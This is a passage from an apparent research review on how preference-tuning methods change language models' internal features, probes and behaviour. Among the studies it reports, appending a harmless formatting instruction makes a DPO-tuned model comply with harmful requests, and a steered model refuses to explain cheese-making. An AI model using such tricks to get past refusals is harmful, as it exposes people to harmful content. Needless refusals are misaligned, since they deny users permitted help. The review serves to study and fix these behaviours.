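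BatchTopK also has its own bias, which favors shared features. For example, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a tuned-only feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting features separately for each model. They got more tuned-only features, but decoupling increased and no more of them passed the test. Competition from shared features may also explain a result in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), where features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret.

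### How many tuned-only features survived

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26, using web text and chat conversations. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two pairs of Llama models and on two models with further specialised training. In the table, a tuned-only feature counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

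| Models compared | Standard crosscoder: tuned-only | False | BatchTopK: tuned-only | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

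The standard crosscoder overstated the number of new concepts Gemma gained from chat training, putting it at more than 3,000. The cutoff of 0.6 is also lenient, since a feature can pass when the concept is half as strong in the base model. Only 13 of the 3,176 features had ratios below 0.2 on both variants of the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 such features, more than twice the 134 it classed as tuned-only, so the norm cutoff misses some features specific to the chat model.

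The last two rows are the most relevant to preference training because they start from models that can already follow instructions, as preference training usually does. Further training produced no tuned-only features with BatchTopK in either case, but it was medical fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on reasoning, not preference training. The comparisons between base and chat models don't isolate preference training either.

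A feature that passes the test may still not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that the crosscoder can't separate a concept the model learned during chat training from an old one that the chat model uses on different texts. This limits what we can learn about refusal from their results, since base models already seem to encode much of what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

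### What the chat-only features represent

Many of the 134 features in Gemma respond to recognisable properties of a conversation. One fires on false claims by the user, another on requests for a summary, and another after jokes. A feature for personal questions reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Another feature fired on a question about the current price of gold, which the model can't look up, but not on a question about what determines the price.

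Several features related to refusal have different triggers. One fired strongly on a question about building a bomb and not at all on a hostile remark about French people. Another did the reverse. A third fired on both, and a fourth fired after the model had already refused. These separate triggers are compatible with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction controls refusal in chat models, because a model could recognise different kinds of harmful request separately and still use one direction to produce the refusal.

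Minder and colleagues tested whether two of these features affect behaviour by adding them to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful instructions, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalisations. Both times it went on to discuss how to make cheese. The second result is weaker evidence because the stereotype feature needed five times its highest normal activation for the best effect.

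A tester who tried many prompts could also have found that the chat model gives different reasons for refusing harmful requests than for refusing offensive generalisations. The features suggest that the model represents these triggers separately before it starts to answer, which the tester could not establish from its refusals alone.

### How much chat behaviour the features restore

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models the features explain, which steering one prompt at a time can't show. They fed the base model's layer-13 activations into the chat model's later layers, added chosen features using the chat model's directions, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the real chat model's.

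Replacing the base model's version of every feature with the chat model's version reduced the divergence between the two models by 59% over whole answers, in both the standard and the BatchTopK crosscoder. The same replacement reduced it by 78% over nine tokens near the start of the answer. The two models differ most at the start, where the divergence was more than three times as large as over the whole answer.

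The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the two models. When the researchers transferred only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, they recovered slightly more of the chat model's behaviour over whole answers than when they transferred the crosscoder's features, but much less near the start of the answer. The crosscoder evidently captures how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues.

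Another version of the experiment tested whether features with large norm differences matter more. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ from the BatchTopK crosscoder, to match the number of tuned-only features in the standard crosscoder. The half with the highest values reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the other half by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half with the highest values reduced it no more than the rest did. Ranking that crosscoder's features by Latent Scaling instead identified the influential ones. This is good evidence that Latent Scaling measures something real, because the researchers computed it from activations alone and it still predicted an effect on the output.

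The 50% comes from a group of 1,588 features (half of 3,176), most of which fall outside the chat-only class, so it isn't the contribution of the 134 chat-only features. Every run also used the chat model's own layers 14 to 26, so whatever chat training changed in those layers was present from the start, and the percentages describe only the part of the gap that the layer-13 activations cause.

### The role of chat-template tokens

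Chat models receive conversations with special markers, called template tokens, that show who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma fire mainly on these tokens.

Minder and colleagues ran the hybrid model again without using any features, copying the chat model's complete activations at the template tokens and keeping the base model's activations everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features, or slightly better. Much of the layer 13 difference that makes the chat model behave differently is therefore found at a few positions that contain no words from the user.

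The last of these markers come after the user's message and before the answer, so they are a natural place for the model to collect information about the request. This fits Laubrock's result that post-training mostly changed the representations at positions after a text and left the text's own representation unchanged. But some of these features may reflect only that the chat model has learned the format, since base models have probably seen few such markers in pretraining. Learning the format doesn't fully explain the refusal features, because their activation at the markers depends on the request.

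### One preference stage in Gemma-2-9b-it

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to compare two models that differ by a single preference stage. The first is Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model. The second is the same model after other researchers trained it further with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). Like DPO, SimPO learns from preferred and rejected answers, but it needs no reference model because it computes an answer's reward from the trained model's own probabilities.

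SimPO raised the model's overall rating by 20 points on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The gain was 15 points after a statistical correction for style. In mathematics, the same correction turned a 10-point gain into a 12-point loss. These results suggest that part of the improvement came from the style of the answers, and Boughorbel and colleagues hoped the model's features would show what else had changed.

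The researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder directly on the two models at layer 20. None of its features was exclusive to either model. Most norm differences lay between 0.3 and 0.6, which the researchers considered too subtle to interpret. They suggest that preference training on a model that can already follow instructions adjusts how the model uses its concepts without adding new ones.

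This direct comparison is the only one in the study that isolates the SimPO stage, and its result agrees with the zeros for medical training and reinforcement learning. It could still have missed changes inside the model, because BatchTopK favours shared features, and a feature can have equal norms in both models while pointing in different directions. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 39% of the shared features had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less between their two directions, a difference that sorting by norm overlooks. Gemma-2-9b-it had also already been through Google's alignment training, so SimPO may have had less to change than a first preference stage would.

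### What the category changes measure

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each of the two tuned models with the pretrained Gemma-2-9b. The crosscoder for Gemma-2-9b-it gave 113 features specific to the tuned model, and the one for the SimPO version gave 92. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, described what those texts had in common, and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes. A later experiment repeated this analysis on a version of Gemma-2-9b-it trained with DPO.

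The table shows each class's share of the features. The numbers in brackets, which don't appear in the paper, are the whole numbers that fit the published shares if the totals are 112, 89 and 109.

| Class | Gemma-2-9b-it | SimPO version | Reported change with SimPO | DPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and style | 6.25% (7) | 8.99% (8) | +43.8% | 5.50% (6) |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% (18) | 21.35% (19) | +32.8% | 14.68% (16) |
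| Information processing | 16.96% (19) | 17.98% (16) | +6.0% | 14.68% (16) |
| Format and structure | 10.71% (12) | 11.24% (10) | +4.9% | 12.84% (14) |
| User interaction | 14.29% (16) | 12.36% (11) | −13.5% | 18.35% (20) |
| Specialised capabilities | 28.57% (32) | 23.60% (21) | −17.4% | 25.69% (28) |
| Error handling | 6.25% (7) | 4.49% (4) | −28.1% | 8.26% (9) |

The paper's abstract reports that SimPO enhanced safety mechanisms by 32.8%, but by these counts the number of safety features went from 18 to 19. Their share of all features rose mostly because the total fell. For the same reason, the share for information processing rose by 6% even though it lost three features. If the features were independent random draws, a gap in the safety share at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

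The changes in individual categories rest on even fewer features. Instruction following rose by 151.7%, apparently from two features to four. Hallucination detection fell by 68.5%, from four features to one, and model self-reference fell by 44.1%, from nine to four. With DPO, the safety share fell by 9%, or two features. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that DPO may improve style at the expense of safety, but the numbers are too small to support this contrast.

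The study used BatchTopK and Latent Scaling to control for both crosscoder artefacts, which makes it more likely that each feature is specific to a tuned model when compared with the pretrained one. These controls don't make the two lists comparable with each other, because the lists come from separately trained crosscoders, and separate training runs can divide the same activations into different features. Training a second crosscoder on the same pair of models, from a different random start, would show how much the category shares vary when the models stay the same. The paper doesn't report this control. In the one crosscoder that both tuned models shared, the differences between them were slight.

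A feature's label also doesn't establish what the feature does in the model. One that fires on texts containing fabricated claims might help the model detect them, help it produce them, or merely respond to their topic. Boughorbel and colleagues didn't steer or remove any feature, and they acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what caused the differences in performance. They also connect the decline in features for code and mathematics to the LMArena ratings, but the SimPO version's coding rating rose even after the style correction, and its mathematics rating fell only when corrected for style.

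They argue that these shifts are visible only through model diffing. But inventing facts is a behaviour, and to find out whether SimPO made it more likely, asking both models several hundred factual questions would be more reliable than relying on a change from four features to one.

### Training an SAE on the difference

There is a simpler way to look for what tuning changed. Researchers can subtract the base model's activations from the tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

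$$\delta = h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j z_j d_j + b.$$

A concept with strength 5 in both models cancels out, while one that rises from 5 to 7 leaves a difference of 2 for the SAE to reconstruct. Each feature has only one direction, so latent decoupling can't occur, and unchanged concepts don't take up space in the dictionary.

In exploratory experiments on the same two Gemma 2 2B models, this kind of SAE restored 88% of the divergence between base and chat behaviour at layer 13, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. It still restored 82% with a dictionary cut to 2,304 features, so its advantage didn't depend on having more features.

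It also helped the researchers find a phrase that chat training suppresses. They gave the chat model's later layers the base model's layer-13 activations and let this hybrid continue the sentence "I'm here to help with any questions". In 42% of 1,000 runs, it added "or concerns". Adding one feature from the difference SAE reduced this to 2%. The example is trivial, but it shows that tuning can work by making a phrase less likely, which researchers can easily overlook when they search only for new concepts.

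The subtraction also discards information. A concept that rises from 0 to 2 and one that rises from 5 to 7 both give a difference of 2, so the SAE can't show whether tuning introduced a concept or strengthened an existing one. A crosscoder can help because it keeps the norms for both models. The difference SAE could also miss a shift that is the same on every prompt, like the one Raina and colleagues reported for DPO. The constant term $b$ would absorb it without any feature needing to fire, so a test for such a shift should examine $b$ as well as the features.

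Researchers have adapted the crosscoder to other comparisons. The Delta-Crosscoder is a variant for narrow fine-tuning, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a version for models with different architectures. For Gemma-2-9b-it and its SimPO version, a difference SAE would be a sensible next test, because a crosscoder uses nearly all of its dictionary for what the two models share. A difference SAE would compare the two models directly, without going through the pretrained model. Researchers could then add its features to Gemma-2-9b-it and measure how much of SimPO's effect on the answers those features reproduce.

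## How six training objectives change the internal encoding of preferences

Researchers use crosscoders to look for concepts that tuning added to a model. They can also test whether a tuned model's activations contain readable information about the preferences themselves, such as which of two answers people liked better. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on this question. Some made preferences easier to read from the activations, and others made them harder. Researchers had already tried to recover the feedback signal from small models in 2023.

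### Recovering word scores from small models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, examined whether RLHF teaches a model the preferences behind its feedback. They chose a task in which every word has a known score, and trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The scores came from VADER, a list of words that human raters had scored from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The reward for a text was the sum of its words' scores, divided by 5 and limited to between −10 and 10.

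After this training, they trained SAEs on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most. They then built sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far the activations on "great" and "awful" were from those on "okay". They made the distance positive for the positive word and negative for the negative one. They trained a linear probe to predict this signed distance from the SAE outputs and compared its predictions with the VADER scores.

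The agreement was weak. Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, which means the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other two models, tau was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones. They gave the correct sign to 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words.

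The probe on GPT-Neo-125m wrongly gave "precious" a score of −0.81, for example, while its VADER score is 2.7. Errors were larger on words that the tuned models seldom generated, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the models hadn't learned the feedback for those words. But the probe may instead have been inaccurate on them. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, because the probe is the only evidence of what the model learned about each word.

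They also used DPO to train four models to be either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. Probes on these models only had to tell positive examples from negative ones, and all were at least 99.8% accurate. We can learn little about DPO from this result, because a pretrained model probably also distinguishes toxic text from harmless text. The study's baseline was a regression with random weights, but the same probe on the untuned model would have been the useful comparison.

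In one causal experiment, GPT-4 picked features that seemed relevant to the film-review task, and the researchers set them to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. A behavioural test could also have shown which scores the models had learned, by counting how much more or less often they used each word after training.

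### The six objectives

Sinha and colleagues started from three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. They tuned each with DPO, with SimPO, and with four other objectives:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning in RLHF, makes answers more likely when they score better than expected, and limits how far each update can go.
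- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer with a term that raises its odds, $p/(1-p)$, relative to those of the rejected answer.
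- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers with the label "desirable" or "undesirable", so it doesn't need pairs.

The KTO loss uses the same log-ratio $s(y)$ as DPO. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) gives it as

$$\lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,[s(y) - z])\big] \;\text{ if } y \text{ is desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,[z - s(y)])\big] \;\text{ if it is undesirable},$$

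where $z$ is a baseline that the algorithm estimates from each batch. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains, and a developer can imitate this by making $\lambda_U$ larger than $\lambda_D$.

| Objective | Learns from | Reference model | Learning rate in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Its own answers, with scores | Yes | 0.000003 |
| GRPO | Its own answers, with scores | Usually, but the study set the penalty to zero | 0.000001 |
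| DPO | Pairs of answers | Yes | 0.0000005 |
| SimPO | Pairs of answers | No | 0.0000005 |
| ORPO | Pairs of answers | No | 0.000005 |
| KTO | Single labelled answers | Yes | 0.0000005 |

All the training data came from versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by an AI model. The researchers trained only small LoRA adapters on the attention layers. The paper calls the starting models "base" models, but they had already been through instruction tuning. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of one additional preference stage and shows little about what a first preference stage does to a pretrained model.

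### A probe on the difference between two answers

For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the preferred answer, $x_w$, and of the rejected answer, $x_l$, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a linear probe to output 1 for $x_w - x_l$ and 0 for $x_l - x_w$. With probe weights $u$, the predicted probability that the first answer is the preferred one is

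$$\sigma\big(u \cdot (x_w - x_l)\big) = \sigma\big(u \cdot x_w - u \cdot x_l\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $u \cdot x$ as the score. The probe is therefore a reward model that scores an answer with a linear function of the language model's activations. If the two states are (3, 1) and (2, 2) and the weights are (2, 1), the scores are 7 and 6, and the probe gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

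The study calls preferences more linearly separable when this probe is more accurate. An accuracy of 80% means that the preferred answer got the higher score in 80% of pairs. The researchers fitted a new probe at every layer of every model, using 10,000 pairs, and reported the accuracy at each model's best layer. The table lists these accuracies with each model's MT-Bench score, out of 10.

| Training | Llama: probe | Llama: MT-Bench | Qwen: probe | Qwen: MT-Bench | SmolLM: probe | SmolLM: MT-Bench |
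|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 6.33 | 89.0% | 7.35 | 76.6% | 4.84 |
| PPO | 84.7% | 6.23 | 89.0% | 7.37 | 76.6% | 4.94 |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 6.62 | 89.1% | 7.33 | 76.6% | 4.59 |
| DPO | 80.3% | 6.45 | 84.7% | 7.39 | 76.7% | 4.70 |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 2.12 | 85.4% | 5.41 | 76.9% | 4.70 |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 6.36 | 94.8% | 7.35 | 81.8% | 4.69 |
| KTO | 95.8% | 6.31 | 97.0% | 7.28 | 92.2% | 4.70 |

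KTO and GRPO raised separability in all three models, while PPO and SimPO left it almost unchanged. DPO and ORPO lowered it by about 4 to 6 percentage points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

Changes in the probe's accuracy didn't match changes in answer quality. KTO raised the accuracy on Llama by more than 11 points, but the MT-Bench score stayed the same. DPO and ORPO both lowered the accuracy, but DPO left Llama as good a chatbot as before, while ORPO made it much worse. The probe could still pick the preferred answer from the ORPO-tuned model's activations 79% of the time, slightly more often than with the untuned SmolLM, which scored more than twice as high on MT-Bench.

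Small differences in the MT-Bench scores probably mean little, because each score averages only 80 turns, judged by another language model. On Llama, the probe's best layer was the same after SimPO as before tuning, and its weights were almost the same size. SimPO may therefore hardly have changed the model, but the score still rose by 0.29. DPO's gain of 0.12 could easily be chance. ORPO's fall of more than four points is far too large to be chance, and MT-Bench alone was enough to detect it.

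### Why lower separability need not mean worse alignment

The probe reads the model's activations after a complete answer from the dataset, but a chatbot has to make good answers likely before it writes them. The probe therefore tests something closer to judging answers than to writing them. Training could improve a model's writing without making its activations more useful for judging.

An activation can also contain information that a linear probe can't extract. Suppose an activation encodes only an answer's length, and people prefer medium-length answers to short or long ones. A linear score can rise or fall with length but can't peak in the middle, so the probe would do badly even though the activation contains everything needed to predict the preference.

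Lower separability might sometimes be an improvement. For example, a probe that relied on annotators' bias towards longer answers would become less accurate if training made the model represent length less strongly.

Higher separability has other possible explanations. Sinha and colleagues took the probe's pairs from UltraFeedback, which they had also used to tune the models, and they don't describe keeping any pairs out of tuning. They tested each probe on pairs it hadn't been fitted to, but the language model may have seen those pairs with their labels, and its activations may partly reflect memorized labels. They also drew the pairs from the version of the dataset "corresponding" to each setup. KTO's version differs from DPO's, so some of the KTO gain might come from easier pairs. Testing every model on one set of pairs that none had trained on would remove both problems.

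The researchers acknowledge that they made no causal interventions, so their results show what a probe can read, but not whether the models use it. Future work could test this by adding the probe's direction $u$ to each tuned model's activations and seeing whether its answers improve. Researchers could also compare behaviour alone by counting how often each model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and checking whether this share rises and falls with the probe's accuracy.

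### How well the features explain the differences

Sinha and colleagues used SAEs and crosscoders to explain the probe results. They propose that DPO lowered separability by rotating features that the original and tuned models share, and that ORPO lowered it by weakening those features.

Rotation alone can't explain the DPO result. If training rotated the whole activation space, a newly fitted probe could be just as accurate with its weights rotated in the same way. The features would have to move relative to each other, for example so that information about preferences overlapped with something unrelated. The study doesn't show that this happened.

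The SAE results are hard to rely on. The researchers report training each SAE on only 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That makes about 98 updates, fewer than the 100 over which they say the learning rate warmed up. They give a dictionary size of 4,096, but the three features they analyse are numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132, so at least one of these details must be wrong. They also report that ORPO lowered one feature's median activation in Qwen by 400%, but an activation that can't be negative can fall by at most 100%.

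Differences in layer depth may also explain why total feature activation in Llama was about four times as high after KTO and ORPO. The paper concludes from this increase that the two methods concentrate preferences in a few strong features. But their SAEs came from layers 24 and 25, while the untuned model's came from layer 11. In Qwen, where the SAEs for KTO and the untuned model both came from layer 24, the totals were close, at 600 and 573.

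The crosscoders have similar problems. Between 94% and 97% of their features were dead, meaning they had stopped firing. The researchers had forced 6% of the features to be shared by both models, which is more than the share still active in any crosscoder. If most of the active features belonged to this forced group, the setup would explain the high degree of sharing. Also, in 17 of the 18 comparisons, a feature counted as exclusive to the tuned model if its norm there was even slightly larger than in the original. Under the cutoff that Minder and colleagues used, the norm would have to be five times as large.

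The paper attributes KTO's success to a heavier penalty on undesirable answers, but its training settings list a weight of 1 for both desirable and undesirable answers. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so its poor results may be due more to this setting than to the objective. A fairer test would repeat each method at several learning rates and compare models whose outputs had moved equally far from the original model's.

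### Differences between runs of the same method

The probe accuracies are more reliable than the feature analysis. With 10,000 pairs, sampling error would typically shift an accuracy by less than half a point, so it can't explain the 4-point drops after DPO. But a different random seed for DPO might have given a different result, and Sinha and colleagues don't report any repeated tuning runs.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much such reruns can differ. They ran 500 texts through Qwen3-1.7B and recorded the 10,000 strongest links between SAE features at layers 14 and 22 that fired on the same text. They then scored the difference between models' sets of links from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

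After 29 steps of SFT, models trained with different seeds differed from the original by 0.057 to 0.061 and from each other by 0.034 to 0.038. The DPO models differed from the original by 0.032 to 0.036 and from each other by 0.030 to 0.033. Only one of the four DPO models, and none of the five GRPO models, differed from the original by more than the largest difference between two runs. A researcher who compared the original with a single DPO or GRPO model could therefore have mistaken ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the objective.

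This doesn't show that the probe results are noise. Chen and colleagues trained on function calling, used a different measure and kept the training short. They point out that a small distance can't rule out a change that all runs share. They also prove that a few reruns provide limited statistical evidence, however large the effect. If the original model is treated as one more run, equally likely to be the odd one out, four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5, and reaching 1/20 would take 19 reruns.

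Published models also suggest that the objective is only one influence among several, since the same objective doesn't always produce the same amount of change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the share of weights that stayed practically unchanged during tuning. It was 50% in one ORPO model and 73% in another by the same developer, 52% and 75% in two PPO models, and between 59% and 79% in four SimPO models. DPO left 76% unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter model and 88% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The models also differ in their data and starting points, so these figures can't isolate any single cause.

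### How far DPO moves a model compared with SFT

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* They used either SFT or DPO to train separate versions of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repeating text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they selected a small set of neurons whose activations predicted it, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and measured how much the directions before training overlapped with those after it. The average overlap was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT, where 1 means no change. They conclude that SFT rewrites a model's internal geometry, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses it.

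DPO may have preserved more of the geometry simply because it changed the behaviour less. On one of the paper's two behaviour scores, the SFT models trained to be more and less sycophantic scored 0.886 and 0.442, while the corresponding DPO models scored 0.370 and 0.342. Wang and colleagues also steered 23 models along the directions for repetition, which changed how much the models repeated themselves. This is good evidence that these directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that DPO acts through them.

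*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared DPO with SFT and several related methods on mathematics, using Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. SFT and a close variant produced almost identical hidden states, while DPO's hidden states differed strongly from those of the other methods in the last third of the layers. DPO also solved more school maths problems than any other method. However, these comparisons are between tuned models, so a large difference could mean that DPO changed the original model a lot, or that the other methods changed it in similar ways and DPO changed it less. Measuring each tuned model's distance from the original would distinguish these explanations.

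## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to the preference data behind it

Measuring how much tuning changed a model doesn't show which training examples caused the change. Retraining on altered data can show this, as in Laubrock's authorship task, but a developer with several hundred thousand preference pairs first has to decide which ones to alter. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used a model's activations to rank the pairs, then removed or relabelled the highest-ranked ones and repeated the DPO training.

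Researchers compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, which isolates the effect of the DPO stage. The DPO data is also public and contains 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o, not a person, graded them using a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

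### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

After DPO, adding a harmless formatting instruction to a harmful request sometimes makes the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. Xiao and Aranguri call this distractor-triggered compliance. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's web version of the study, gives an extreme example. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the SFT and DPO models both refused every time. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the SFT model still always refused, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

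The average effect is much smaller. On 120 real user prompts of this form, the SFT model almost never gave a harmful response, while the DPO model did so about 7.6% of the time. The rate was 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and a person who checked 500 of its judgments agreed with 90.6%.

Anyone who thought of adding such an instruction could find this behaviour by prompting the model. Standard tests showed little sign of it, as DPO had raised the model's score on school maths from 53.8% to 72.5% and lowered its rate of refusing harmless requests from 14.4% to 6.8%.

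### From responses to a ranking of pairs

To get clear examples of the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri first had the language model Grok write 8,000 harmful requests. Both checkpoints then answered each request 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without it. They kept the 150 requests to which only the DPO model gave any toxic answers, and only with the instruction.

For each of these prompts $p$, they took a harmful response $r_1$ from the DPO model and a refusal $r_0$ from the SFT model. They fed both through the SFT model and averaged the residual stream at layer 20 over the tokens of each response. Writing $\bar a$ for this average, the behaviour vector is

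$$v_b = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0).$$

The mean of the 150 vectors is their probe. (Unlike the linear probes in earlier sections, it is a difference of averages and not a trained classifier.) Each preference pair $d$ gets a vector in the same way, from its accepted response minus its rejected one:

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-).$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between $v_d$ and the probe. Suppose the probe is (2, 1), and a pair's accepted and rejected responses have average activations of (5, 4) and (1, 1). Their difference, $v_d$, is (4, 3), so the score is 0.98. If GPT-4o had preferred the other response, the score would be −0.98.

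A simplified model shows why this score might predict the effect of training. Suppose the log-ratio in the DPO loss were a linear function of a response's average activation, $s(y) = \theta \cdot \bar a(y)$, with $\theta = 0$ at the start. One step of size $\eta$ on pair $d$ would then add $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\beta\, v_d$ to $\theta$, and the log-ratio of the harmful response minus that of the refusal would change by

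$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\beta\; v_d \cdot v_b.$$

If the two vectors point in similar directions, training on the preference pair would make the harmful response more likely. But real DPO changes weights in every layer, so the ranking remains a hypothesis until someone retrains the model.

The method uses the SFT model to examine the training data. It uses the DPO model only to write responses and does not analyse that model's activations, so it does not show how the tuned model produces the behaviour.

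### Steering the SFT model

To test whether the probe's direction could cause the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri multiplied it by 2 and added it to the SFT model's activations at layer 20. The rate of harmful responses rose from about zero to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly changed for requests without one. Adding the direction is therefore enough to cause the behaviour in a model that hasn't been trained with DPO. But 29% is almost four times the rate that DPO produced, and the experiment doesn't show that DPO produces the behaviour by shifting activations in this direction.

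Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the probe represents distractor-triggered compliance specifically, not harmfulness in general. Another possibility is that the SFT model refuses with or without a formatting instruction but is closer to complying when the instruction is present. A general push towards compliance would then be enough to change its answer only with the instruction, just as one fixed vector could make a model refuse a weapons request but not a cake recipe.

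### Filtering, switching and retraining

To test the data directly, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their accepted and rejected responses, and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint. They compared the probe's ranking with two others. One adapts LESS, a method that scores a training pair by how well its gradient aligns with the gradients on the 150 examples of the behaviour. The other ranks pairs by the difference in toxicity between their two responses, as rated by GPT-5-mini. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, compared with 7.63% with the original data.

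| Change to the data | Random pairs | Gradient | Probe | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 removed | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| 12,000 removed | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| 30,000 removed | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| 3,000 switched | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| 12,000 switched | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| 30,000 switched | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Switching those pairs instead reduced them by 78%, the largest drop in the table. All nine models trained without top-ranked pairs did better than all three trained without randomly chosen pairs, which is strong evidence that particular pairs caused much of the behaviour.

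The results for switching are harder to interpret. Switching 30,000 random pairs reduced harmful responses by 35%, so the 78% isn't entirely due to choosing the right pairs. In the simplified model, switching a pair should have twice the effect of removing it, because it replaces a push towards the behaviour with an equal push away from it. But switching 3,000 or 12,000 of the probe's pairs had less effect than removing them. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a small number of corrected pairs can't overcome the noise in the rest.

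The evidence that the probe beats the other rankings is weak. It came last of the three when 3,000 pairs were removed. With 30,000 removed, it led the judge by 0.75 points, but the three models trained with random pairs removed differ from one another by up to 1.5 points. The published error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

Filtering left maths performance unchanged. Switching 30,000 of the pairs the probe selected lowered it from 72.5% to 68.2%, but switching random pairs lowered it almost as much.

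Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 leaves out the cost of building the probe, for which the two checkpoints generated 3.2 million responses and GPT-5-mini scored them. The judge's ranking took only about 757,000 ratings, so at the same price per rating, scoring the responses for the probe would have cost over $2,000. Short refusals are probably cheaper to score, though, and a smaller search might have been enough. The gradient method used the same 150 examples as the probe, so its $320 also leaves out this cost, which the judge method doesn't have.

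### What the top-ranked pairs had in common

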